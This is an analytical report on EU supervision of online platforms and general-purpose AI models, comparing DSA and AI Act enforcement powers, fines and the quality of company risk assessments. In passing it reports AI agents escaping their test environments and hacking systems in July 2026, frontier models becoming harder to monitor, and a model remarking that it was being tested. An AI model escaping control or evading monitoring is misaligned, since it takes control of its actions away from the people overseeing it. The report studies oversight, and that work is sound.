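The first report covered risks ranging from child sexual abuse to counterfeit toys. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, quotes its warning that excessive moderation can itself harm civic discourse and free expression. The report also describes AI moderation as both a possible risk factor and a way to reduce risk. Scott reads the emphasis on free speech as a reply to American accusations of censorship. He also notes how much the regulators relied on the companies' own accounts.

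In *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, a paper from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, Watolla (2026) argues that the Board summarised these accounts without evaluating them. The Board's report does not show which risks are most common or how they differ between countries. It lists measures without assessing whether they are reasonable, proportionate or effective, and readers often cannot trace a claim to its source. The Board declined to call any measure a best or even a good practice. Yet UKE, Poland's regulator, told the public in its *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks* (2025) that the Board's report presented "effective measures".

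Most of this criticism is fair, because Article 35 asks for an assessment and for best practices. Readers also have difficulty comparing platforms, which the Board is well placed to do. Watolla found that Snapchat rated severity on three levels, Pinterest on four and Meta on five, while Google used no scale. However, she is wrong to claim that the Board considered only harms that had already occurred. According to the sentence she quotes, the report "does not present" an overview of such harms.

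The second report, dated 1 July 2026, covers 25 services and the year to mid-February. The European Board for Digital Services (2026) now groups some measures by type of service, such as marketplaces or pornographic sites, as Watolla had recommended. The report gives particular attention to children and includes some risks that platforms missed but several independent experts identified. But it again names no good practices, leaving that to later editions. It also relies on the published versions of the platforms' reports, although the Commission holds the complete ones.

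The AI Act does not require a similar overview of the risks from general-purpose models. The *International AI Safety Report* reviews many of the same dangers, but it draws on published evidence, not on confidential Model Reports. The AI Office could publish an overview showing, for example, how many providers test for each risk and which safeguards they use. It would have to word the overview carefully, because the European Commission expects the safety chapter to concern only a "small number" of providers, so readers could often guess which company a finding described.

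## Supervising and enforcing

When a company's risk assessment is inadequate, the Commission has to prove it and make the company act. Under the DSA, the Commission relies mainly on evidence from the company's documents, data and premises, while under the AI Act it can also test the model. It has used its DSA powers since 2023, but its powers over general-purpose models apply only from 2 August 2026.

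### The powers compared

| Power | DSA: very large platforms | AI Act: general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Simple request or binding decision (Art. 67) | Request that the provider must answer (Art. 91) |
| Inspect premises | Yes (Art. 69) | No |
| Examine the technology | Access to databases and algorithms (Art. 72) | Evaluation of the model (Art. 92) |
| Order interim measures | Urgent risk of serious damage to users (Art. 70) | Urgent risk to health, safety or other public interests |
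| Make commitments binding | Yes (Art. 71) | Yes (Art. 93) |
| Fine for a breach | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover (Art. 74) | Up to 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher (Art. 101) |
| Fine for false information | Up to 1% of turnover (Art. 74) | Same maximum as for a breach (Art. 101) |
| Impose daily penalties | Up to 5% of average daily turnover (Art. 76) | No |
| Take the product off the market | Temporary block through a national court, as a last resort | Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Art. 93) |

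Under the DSA, officials can enter a platform's offices, copy records and ask staff how an algorithm works. They have no such powers over model providers. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that officials enforcing the AI Act may question company staff, but that power comes from the rules on AI systems, not models. The European Parliament and Council's July 2026 amendments allow the AI Office to inspect companies whose AI systems it supervises, seal their premises and records, and question their staff.

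The AI Office could inspect OpenAI's premises to investigate ChatGPT, but not to investigate the underlying model alone. It may use what it finds only for the purposes of the AI Act, which include the rules on models, so inspecting a chatbot could plausibly support a case about the model behind it. But it can inspect only premises in the EU, and most leading developers train and test their models in the United States.

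The Commission may evaluate a model if the provider's information is not enough to judge whether it complies, or to investigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The Commission adopts a decision specifying the access it wants, the conditions and the deadline.
2. It can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, including the source code, the weights and the servers that run the model.
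3. It can make the provider switch off logging that would record how officials use the model. This stops the provider from learning the test questions.
4. It runs the tests itself or appoints independent experts. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in the previous 12 months, and the provider can object to its choice.

If a provider claims in its Model Report that a filter blocks nearly all requests for help with nerve agents, officials could test the claim by sending the model a thousand such requests, with and without the filter. If half got past the filter, the Commission would have strong evidence against the claim within days. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The AI Act does not create a licensing system, however, so a provider can release a model without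 waiting for the Commission to test it.

If an evaluation raises serious concerns about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce it. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen reports that on 11 September 2026 a Commission spokesman publicly mentioned recalls for "extreme cases". The provider may avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding. The Commission can reopen the case if the provider breaks them, if it relied on misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

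In an emergency, the European Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is initial evidence of a breach. This power appears in the Commission's implementing regulation, not in the AI Act's articles on models. A company could argue that the Commission cannot give itself such a power through procedural rules. The Commission could reply that Article 93 of the Act already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only settles when it may do so.

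### The maximum fine

For a company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fines are:

- DSA: 6% × €50 billion = €3 billion
- AI Act, as a model provider: 3% × €50 billion = €1.5 billion

The AI Act's alternative maximum of €15 million matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million under the AI Act, compared with €6 million under the DSA.

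The AI Act is stricter than the DSA in some respects. If the €50 billion company gave the Commission false information, it could be fined up to €500 million under the DSA but up to €1.5 billion as a model provider. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives an even higher limit for AI systems that break the new ban on sexual images: 7% of turnover, or €3.5 billion for this company. Under the DSA, however, the Commission could charge the company nearly €7 million for each day it ignored an order. The Commission cannot impose daily penalties on model providers, although it can fine them for ignoring a measure.

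Before fining a model provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages. The DSA's minimum is 14 days. Under the AI Act, the Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

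### The DSA record from 2023 to early 2026

The table lists the main results in the order the Commission reached them. "Preliminary findings" are the Commission's formal statement of what it thinks a company has done wrong, and the company can still contest them.

| Date | Company | Opened | Result | Based on Articles 34 and 35? | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 July 2024 | X | 18 December 2023 | Preliminary findings on verification badges, advertising archive and data access | No | 7 |
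| 5 August 2024 | TikTok | 22 April 2024 | Binding commitments to withdraw the TikTok Lite rewards programme | Yes | 3.5 |
| 15 May 2025 | TikTok | 19 February 2024 | Preliminary findings on advertising archive | No | 15 |
| 18 June 2025 | AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | Binding commitments on several duties | Partly | 15 |
| 18 June 2025 | AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | Preliminary findings on illegal products | Yes | 15 |
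| 28 July 2025 | Temu | 31 October 2024 | Preliminary findings on illegal products | Yes | 9 |
| 24 October 2025 | Meta | 30 April 2024 | Preliminary findings on reporting illegal content, complaints and data access | No | 18 |
| 5 December 2025 | X | 18 December 2023 | Fine of €120 million for the breaches above | No | 24 |
| 5 December 2025 | TikTok | 19 February 2024 | Binding commitments on advertising archive | No | 22 |
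| 6 February 2026 | TikTok | 19 February 2024 | Preliminary findings on addictive design | Yes | 24 |

The Commission's only DSA fine in this period, against X, was for breaching relatively clear rules, such as the requirement to keep a searchable archive of advertisements. When it issued the fine, the Commission was still investigating whether X had done enough under Articles 34 and 35 to counter illegal content and information manipulation, although it had opened both parts of the case on the same day.

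The risk duties have still had some effect. TikTok gave up its rewards programme after 105 days, and AliExpress and Temu both received preliminary findings on their risk assessment or mitigation. But TikTok's commitments meant the Commission did not have to prove a breach, and none of the other risk cases in the table had led to a fine by February 2026.

The clear rules didn't make cases consistently faster, either. Preliminary findings under those rules took 7 to 18 months, compared with 9 to 24 months for the risk duties. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance. Part of the delay probably comes from steps common to all cases, such as collecting documents and giving the company a chance to reply.

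The Temu case shows that a simple test can speed up a case on risk duties. Officials had test purchases made on the site and found that shoppers were very likely to come across illegal products, including unsafe baby toys. Temu's risk assessment had relied on general information about the industry instead of evidence from its own marketplace. The Commission could compare the company's account with the test results, much as it could compare a Model Report with an evaluation.

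### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a partner at Prighter, which represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, gives the date as 29 August. That is too late for the first requests, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already been sent requests.

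One set of questions covered safety and security, including external evaluations and how providers monitor their models after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in the AI Office's informal compliance talks. These companies had to explain how they complied with EU copyright law and supply the missing summaries.

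Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said not every provider received a request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some. It is unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one in August. Relying on informal talks makes sense if they produce the same information as formal requests, but outsiders cannot check whether they do. A company that answers incompletely in these talks also does not face the fine that applies to an incomplete formal reply.

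### Simple requests or binding decisions?

Mätzler reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the DSA, that would mean companies could refuse to answer. For AI systems, the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act likewise let a company ignore a simple request but not a request by decision.

For general-purpose models, however, Article 91 provides for only one kind of request, and the Commission can fine a provider under Article 101 for not complying. The letters were therefore binding requests despite their title, though they were not formal decisions. Mondaq also describes requests to model providers as legally binding and warns of fines for ignoring them.

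A company fined for not answering might still argue in court that the word "simple" in the title led it to believe a reply was voluntary. Before imposing a fine, the Commission could avoid this argument by sending a second letter that clearly states the duty to reply.

Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported in October that the legal form of the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic was not public. If the letters were requests under Article 91, both companies had to answer.

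### From questions to a possible case

The Commission knew of the July incidents before the public did. On 31 July, its officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed them privately, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials left open whether they would follow up formally.

By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). It sent more detailed questions on 6 November. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explained that the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing.

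The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

The duty to have outside experts test very capable models comes from the AI Code, although Virkkunen also told ECO that the AI Act imposes it. Article 55 of the Act requires adversarial testing without specifying who must do it, so the Commission could not fine Meta, which has not signed the Code, merely for relying on its own staff. Signing the Code does not make a provider immune from fines, because codes create no presumption of conformity. The European Parliament and Council confirm this in recital 41 of the amending regulation and give it as a reason why codes no longer need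 formal approval.

Several news outlets described the October requests as an investigation, but a spokesperson for the Commission said on 4 December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, which reported that statement, also cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January.

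Any case about the July incidents would have to resolve the dispute over whether the AI Act covers models being tested. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. This would cover the most worrying incidents, but the Act's testing exemption has no exception for escapes. Bloomberg's sources suggest a firmer basis under Article 55, namely that the companies failed to assess risks during internal research.

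The timing is also a problem because the Commission could not yet impose fines in July. EU law generally prohibits heavier penalties than those that applied when the conduct occurred. A fine would therefore be easier to defend if the Commission based it on later conduct, such as a late incident report in September, a failure to fix weaknesses the company knew about, or a misleading answer to the Commission's questions.

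### Staff, experts and access

In early 2025 the Commission had roughly 120 people working on the DSA and planned to have about 200 by the end of the year. The AI Office had around 125 staff in 2025, but many of them worked on research funding and AI policy rather than supervising models. The Commission set up a new enforcement team for the AI Act in summer 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Very large platforms pay for their own supervision through a yearly fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. The AI Act has no such fee for model providers, so the AI Office depends on the general EU budget.

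The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a research unit that opened in 2023, gives the Commission technical help with the DSA. For the AI Act, the Commission has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to the news site Verdict. In 2025 it also offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help testing models for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

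The panel can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, which can lead the Commission to evaluate a model. The Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without a separate call for applicants, which saves time when an incident needs a quick response. But most people who have tested frontier models have worked with the few companies that build them, so the rules on independence may exclude some of the best-qualified evaluators.

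EU authorities' access to models has improved. Before August the Commission depended on companies' goodwill. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that the Commission was still trying to get access to Anthropic's Mythos. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing both Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. However, ENISA is separate from the AI Office, and its tests do not by themselves count as an evaluation under Article 92.

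The Commission could also demand a model's weights, but then it would have to protect them. If someone stole them from a Commission server, the test would have created a serious risk. The Commission would need its own secure test environment, with protection comparable to that at a leading AI company. Until it has one, it can test a model on the provider's servers, with logging switched off.

The AI Office's new role overseeing AI systems, including those inside very large platforms, adds to its workload. The European Commission says centralising this oversight should make it less fragmented. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on one of these systems, the office must announce within four months whether it will. The Commission can now use its powers over platforms, AI systems and models to supervise ChatGPT, but enforcing all three sets of rules requires staff who understand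 the technology, and they are scarce.

In November, several civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders about this problem. According to Uuk, they argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needs to be able to verify claims about training computation and test results. They also wanted the Commission to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

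### Political pressure

The US government has opposed the enforcement of EU technology law. In December 2025, less than three weeks after the Commission fined X, the US imposed entry bans on Thierry Breton and four people from groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. President Trump has accused the EU of using its laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg writes that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tension between the US and the EU.

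There is less evidence that this pressure has stopped the Commission. It fined X despite earlier American criticism of the DSA, and Fortune reported in July 2026 that the EU had imposed billions of euros in fines on large technology companies within a week, though not necessarily under the DSA. Pressure might still affect when the Commission opens a case or the size of a fine, but outsiders can rarely distinguish these effects from the normal delays of a complicated investigation.

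### Will testing models make enforcement faster?

The AI Office has been slower to open a first case than the Commission was under the DSA. The Commission opened its first DSA case, against X, about 16 weeks after the extra duties began for the first very large platforms. By 4 December 2026, nearly 18 weeks after gaining its powers over models, the AI Office had not opened proceedings against any provider. The comparison slightly favours the DSA team, because the case against X followed years of public controversy, but the AI Office had also had a year of informal contact with providers.

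The length of a case will matter more. If the Commission opened proceedings against a model provider on 15 December 2026 and they took as long as the case that led to X's fine, the decision would come in early December 2028. The provider would probably have replaced the model several times by then. If the proceedings took only as long as the TikTok Lite case, they would end by the end of March 2027.

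Direct testing should help most when a provider makes a specific claim about its model. The Commission can check whether a filter works, whether the model can carry out a certain type of cyberattack, or whether a supposedly minor upgrade has made it more capable. As with the test purchases on Temu, officials can gather the decisive evidence themselves instead of waiting for the company to supply it, and they can repeat the test if the company disputes the result.

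If officials' tests show that a model can help with a cyberattack, the provider can still argue that it has complied with the law because its safeguards are reasonable, attackers could get the same help elsewhere, or the remaining risk is acceptable. The Commission would then have to judge the quality of the provider's risk assessment without a fixed limit on acceptable risk, much as it does under Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA.

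Testing would be even less useful for investigating the July incidents. An evaluation of a released model might reveal similar tendencies, but it would not show what OpenAI's staff knew, how they had configured the test environment or when they noticed the escape. To learn that, the Commission must request internal records from the companies, as it would from a platform.

The Commission is therefore likely to enforce the AI Act faster than the DSA against false claims that it can test, and about as slowly in disputes over judgement. The easiest cases would require no test. Like a DSA case against a platform without an advertising archive, they would involve a plain omission, such as a provider not publishing its training summary or ignoring a request for information. The August letters to more than 30 companies could lead to such a case before the Commission has decided whether any provider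 assessed its systemic risks properly.

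## Testing AI model assessments for the faults found in platform reports

Very large platforms have completed several rounds of risk assessments, and reviewers have found similar faults in each round. Model providers have only begun to write theirs, and the full versions are confidential. But the platform reports show which faults to look for and why companies might repeat them.

### What reviewers found in platform reports

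The review covering the most rounds is ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026). ECNL, a civil society organisation in The Hague, examined how Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube assessed their effects on fundamental rights from 2023 to 2025. The reports each ran to over 100 pages, but ECNL found five gaps:

- vague risk statements: TikTok rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights "Medium" without showing how it reached that rating, and X sorted risks into three tiers without giving the thresholds between them;
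- little attention to rights: no platform covered every right in the EU Charter, and YouTube discussed outsiders' access to personal data but not its own profiling of users for advertising;
- irrelevant or missing data: TikTok cited the number of posts it had removed proactively, but not how much illegal content it had missed;
- unclear use of consultation: Facebook named the subjects on which it had collected feedback, but not what people had told it or how it had responded;
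- neglect of the EU's diversity: the platforms rarely examined how risks differ between countries and languages, and X had no moderator for 13 of the 24 official EU languages.

Even the figures that platforms publish can mislead. In the first half of 2025, YouTube received 483,750 complaints about its moderation and reversed 247,357 decisions, or 51%. TikTok reversed about 43% of the decisions that users challenged, yet claimed that its automated moderation was over 98% accurate. Both TikTok figures could be right, because people mostly appeal when they think the platform has made a mistake. ECNL criticises both companies' risk reports for not discussing why they reversed so many decisions.

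X used appeals to measure the accuracy of the labels it applied to posts whose reach it had restricted. Users appealed about 2% of these labels, and X overturned 1% of those appealed, so it concluded that the labels were about 99% accurate. By the same method, YouTube's moderation would be only 49% accurate. To find the true error rate, a platform would have to check a random sample of all its decisions, including those that nobody appealed.

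*Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025), a policy brief from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, covers the first published round of platforms' risk assessments. The institute found that platforms concentrated on harmful content and neglected their own design. Snap, for example, spent seven pages on physical and mental well-being but did not consider how disappearing messages or its feature for suggesting new contacts might contribute to harm. TikTok presented its screen-time tool as a safeguard without assessing whether it worked, although documents from American court cases show that TikTok's own teams expected such tools to have little effect. The institute also found that platforms and auditors rarely specified their data, metrics and methods, and that each largely took its own approach.

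In the first round of reports, most of the platforms that ECNL examined had no separate section on fundamental rights, but by the third round all except YouTube did. The reports also became easier to read, and platforms more often acknowledged that moderation can itself harm free expression. However, ECNL saw no meaningful improvement in the reports' substance.

Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about elections and civic discourse. The two groups, which campaign for civil liberties and democracy, rated the reports published in late 2025 on four criteria, including whether outsiders could judge if safeguards worked. Meta, Google and LinkedIn never scored above "limited". Most platforms blamed "bad actors" and treated their recommender systems as neutral tools that such people misuse. LinkedIn did consider whether its own design might make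 harm worse, but largely concluded that its professional focus reduced the risk.

The reviewers are mostly campaigners who want fuller reports, and ECNL judged the platforms against its own recommendations. But they looked at different risks and found much the same gaps. The Commission's preliminary findings on TikTok's addictive design also support the complaint that platforms neglect design.

### A checklist for AI providers

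Companies have incentives to write reports like these. Shortly before the first ones came out, *What to Do with the Long-Awaited DSA Systemic Risk Assessments* (Broughton Micova and Enstone, 2024) predicted that platforms would focus on what they control most, such as content moderation, because reporting is a compliance exercise. In *Evaluating the First Systemic Risk and Audit Reports*, a discussion hosted by Jahangir (2025), Jóźwiak called the lack of data "deliberate". The other incentives in the table below are inferences from the reports. The last column gives the closest rule for AI providers, mostly from the Safety and Security chapter by Samwald and colleagues.

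| Fault | Sign in a document | Likely incentive | Rule that counters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague risk statements | A rating such as "medium" with no scale behind it | Nobody can prove a vague rating wrong | Measurable risk tiers and a detailed justification |
| Little attention to rights | Rights grouped together or left out | A close look might threaten a profitable practice | Weak: signatories must consider rights but may decide the risk is not systemic |
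| Irrelevant or missing data | Counts of actions taken, with no results | Data gives critics and regulators evidence | All relevant test results, with methods and sample outputs |
| Unclear use of consultation | A list of meetings | Holding a meeting costs less than changing a product | Signatories must explain how outside evaluators influenced the decision to proceed |
| Neglect of EU diversity | One result for the whole EU, or tests only in English | Each extra language adds cost | No specific rule |
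| Neglect of design | Blame falls on users or attackers | Design changes may reduce revenue or delay a release | Signatories must consider the model's own tendencies, tools and release strategy as sources of risk |

The AI Code's rules are strongest on evidence and weakest on rights and diversity. Its consultation rule covers technical evaluators, but interviews with people a model might harm are only one optional way to gather information.

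Nearly all these rules come from the Code, so a company that has not signed it, such as Meta, could write a report with most of these faults and argue that it meets Article 55 of the AI Act.

### Applying the checklist to a system card

A system card is the closest public substitute for a Model Report. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes Model Reports as "basically system cards" that companies give to the AI Office.

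Anthropic released its card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the model on 29 September 2025. The card is a useful early test because Anthropic had signed the AI Code that summer and the duties for new models had applied for eight weeks. Newer cards may be better or worse.

The card is vaguer about cyberattacks than about weapons. Anthropic released the model under the safeguards that its policy links to a threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) names version 2.2 as Anthropic's policy at the time, and that version had no capability threshold for cyberattacks. Readers could see how well the model did on cyber tests, but not which result would have stopped the release. The Code requires Anthropic to have measurable tiers for cyber offence, which it may have set out for the AI Office in a separate document.

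The card contains far more test data than a typical platform report. In *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute compares the card with the Code's requirement to draw out a model's full abilities. The institute notes that Anthropic used "flexible token constraints" in cyber tests, so the model could write and reason at greater length. In some tests on weapons, Anthropic gave the model five attempts at each task and counted a success if any attempt worked.

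The number of attempts makes a large difference. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in five is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

A company could report that the same model succeeds 20% or 67% of the time, depending on the method it used. Readers cannot interpret the score without knowing the method, just as they cannot interpret X's claim of 99% accuracy without knowing that it is based on appeals.

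Anthropic also disclosed a weakness in its evidence. In about 13% of its conversations with an automated tester, the model remarked that the situation might be a test, writing in one, "I think you're testing me". Liberties and EPD found that TikTok, by contrast, disclosed no negative findings, although it described its recommender system more clearly than before.

On consultation, the card includes findings from two outside organisations that tested the model before release, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. The testers were technical experts, not people from groups the model might harm.

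Anthropic's card is weakest on rights and diversity. It contains a test for social bias, but the questions are in English and draw on American stereotypes, so a good score does not show whether the model would treat a Roma job applicant in Slovakia fairly. The card has much the same fault here as the platform reports, and the Code does little to correct it.

### How other companies compare

One model card cannot represent the industry, and Anthropic publishes more than many of its competitors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies. Only three had committed to publishing their risk assessments on a continuing basis, while most only listed the kinds of risk they would consider. Amazon, G42, Magic and Meta scored 50% on this criterion because they also promised documents such as model cards, but gave less detail about the risk information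 in them. Google DeepMind scored 25%.

The scores were even lower on who makes decisions about risk. Google DeepMind, xAI, Cohere and Magic each got 10%. Google DeepMind, for example, referred only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". This closely resembles a fault in platform reports, where companies describe their teams in general terms without showing whether those teams have enough staff or authority.

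These scores measure what companies promise in their policies, so a company may do more than its score suggests. Google, for example, publishes model cards despite its low score for disclosure. The study shows that most companies had left themselves free to publish very little, but not that the companies' assessments are poor.

The gap is wider for companies with no policy to score. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers' decision-making lists safety frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

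Early evidence also comes from the public summary of training content, another document the AI Act requires. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, checked these summaries when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, it reports that even the existing summaries were very hard to find. The researchers found the pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident. They also accuse companies of ticking boxes to avoid real compliance.

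Providers had a template for the training summary and a year to prepare before enforcement began. If many still failed to publish it or made it hard to find, there is little reason to expect good public summaries of Model Reports, for which they have no template or deadline. However, a training summary is not a risk assessment, and a company might take more care over a report on weapons than over a list of data sources.

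### Who expects the faults to recur?

The prediction that AI providers will repeat the DSA's failures is an inference from the platforms' risk reports. Nobody appears to have published that argument, and the closest published arguments do not start from those reports.

Chair AI Regulation summarises a paper by Karathanasis, who fears that the Code's risk categories might make the AI Act's unclear definition of systemic risk even easier to exploit. But he does not base this fear on what platforms have done.

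Burnat and Davidson's economic model comes closer. They call it "proxy compliance" when a developer meets the visible requirements but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society. Even without independent audits or customers who can switch, such a developer would make some effort to prevent harm, because the required documents still give a regulator some evidence. In their invented example, the developer would reduce the probability of harm from 60% to about 42%.

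Their argument uses some evidence from both industries. They cite their own earlier work on how X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta restrict the data that outsiders need to check the platforms' claims, and a 2025 study which found that many AI companies had only partly complied with their voluntary commitments to the White House. This evidence makes it more plausible that the faults in platform reports will recur in AI model assessments, but the voluntary commitments carried no threat of a fine.

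Most of the optimists wrote in July 2025, when the AI Code came out. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, expected the Code to push leading developers towards measurably safer practices. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the safety chapter a minimum standard that goes "far beyond current industry practices".

CSET's assessment seems to conflict with Brundage's view that the Code was close to what careful companies already did. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* helps explain how both could be partly right. It matches passages from over a dozen companies' documents to measures in the Code's third draft, but warns that a match does not indicate compliance. For example, a company may already publish tests for cyberattacks without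 a rule about which result is unacceptable.

The chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the safety chapter called it the best framework of its kind in the world, but thought its success depended on the Commission. In their statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the computation threshold within a few years. They asked for a dedicated whistleblower channel and a unit to follow technical developments. Their warnings are more informative than their praise because they were judging their own work.

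### Companies that judge their own risk

ECNL found that the platforms never explained what level of risk they considered acceptable. Signatories of the AI Code must explain this, but they still choose the level themselves. They apply it when they are most tempted to err in their own favour, because they have finished an expensive model and competitors are close behind.

Suppose a company sets a cyber risk tier at 50% success on a set of attack tasks, and its new model scores 55%. The company could add the safeguards it had planned for that tier, or it could decide that the test exaggerates the danger and raise the tier's threshold to 70%. Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its policy shows that a company may loosen a safety commitment when it thinks competitors won't meet the same standard.

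The Code makes such a change harder to hide, because the signatory has already set out its tiers and their safeguards in its Framework. The Code also requires the signatory to state in its Model Report the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. If the signatory changes its Framework, such as by moving a threshold, it must record the date, what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the full text. A platform, by comparison, can rate the same risk "medium" every year without contradicting itself.

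Whether this works will become clear when models first reach the tiers that signatories have set. If signatories usually respond by adding safeguards or delaying the release, their own criteria have restrained them. If they usually raise the threshold for the tier in the weeks before a release and the AI Office accepts it, the weakness has recurred. The Office can check this by comparing the dates of test results with the dates of changes to the tiers. Outsiders can do so only if companies publish both and keep their old policies online.

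### Reviewers who check documents

DSA auditors mostly examined whether platforms had followed a process. The AI Office could easily do the same, because it has few staff and Model Reports are long. It also has few real outcomes to check for the most serious risks, so it may judge the quality of the paperwork instead.

But the Office can check the tests. Besides the results, signatories must supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and many more if the AI Office asks. An official can read these samples and judge whether the company scored them correctly. Suppose the company wrongly scored one answer in ten as harmless. The chance that a random sample contains at least one of these mistakes is

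- five samples: 1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%
- 50 samples: 1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 99.5%

Five samples therefore give little assurance, but the Office could probably discover the problem with one further request. Platforms have no similar duty to attach random samples of their moderation decisions to their risk reports. Such a duty would have answered much of ECNL's criticism of the platforms' accuracy figures.

After the first 20 or so Model Reports, the AI Office could count how often it requested more samples or repeated a test, and how often this changed a provider's risk estimate or safeguards. If it had done neither, its reviews would have the same weakness as the platform audits. If it had checked many reports and found few errors, the lack of changes would be a good sign.

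### Loose risk categories

TikTok could combine many rights into one rating because Article 34 of the DSA is broad. A signatory of the AI Code can go further and leave most rights out of its full assessment by deciding that the risks to them are not systemic.

The Code is much firmer, however, about the four specified risks. Every signatory must report on cyber offence, so the AI Office can compare how different companies tested similar models. Reviewers of platform reports found such comparisons much harder. In the discussion hosted by Jahangir, Hilary Ross of the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies, investors, academics and civil society groups, explained that platforms had used different methods and benchmarks. She found the lack of official guidance unusual, because other industries that must assess risk typically have standard methods.

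The lists of risks in the first Model Reports should show how loose the categories are in practice. If providers of similar models disagree about whether discrimination is systemic, the definition is not clear enough. If every provider lists only the four specified risks, they may all have treated the search for others as a formality, or they may have searched properly and found nothing else that meets the definition. The AI Office should be able to tell which, because signatories must describe how they searched. It could publish how many providers identified each risk without naming the providers.

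### The complaint that companies assess too much

Karathanasis makes the opposite complaint, that vague duties lead companies to assess too much. In the paper summarised in *AI Act and DSA*, he blames both the DSA's broad categories, such as "civic discourse", and the AI Act's undefined terms. He wants sector-specific guidelines that categorise or quantify the severity and probability of risks.

This complaint is compatible with ECNL's. A company can spend a great deal on a report of over 100 pages and still not explain why it rated a risk "medium". Lawyers may make a report both longer and less informative by adding descriptions of procedures and removing admissions of failure.

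The size of the burden is harder to judge. The summary of Karathanasis's paper contains no cost figures. Brundage estimated that the AI Code's second draft would require about three extra staff, which suggests a modest cost for a large developer that already takes safety seriously. The cost could be much higher for a smaller company that has to build its tests from nothing.

The Code reduces some of this work. Signatories do not have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, and they may cover several models in one report if they cannot explain one model's assessment without the others. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail. These allowances do not help a company decide whether a risk outside the four specified ones is systemic, which is where Karathanasis's objection is strongest.

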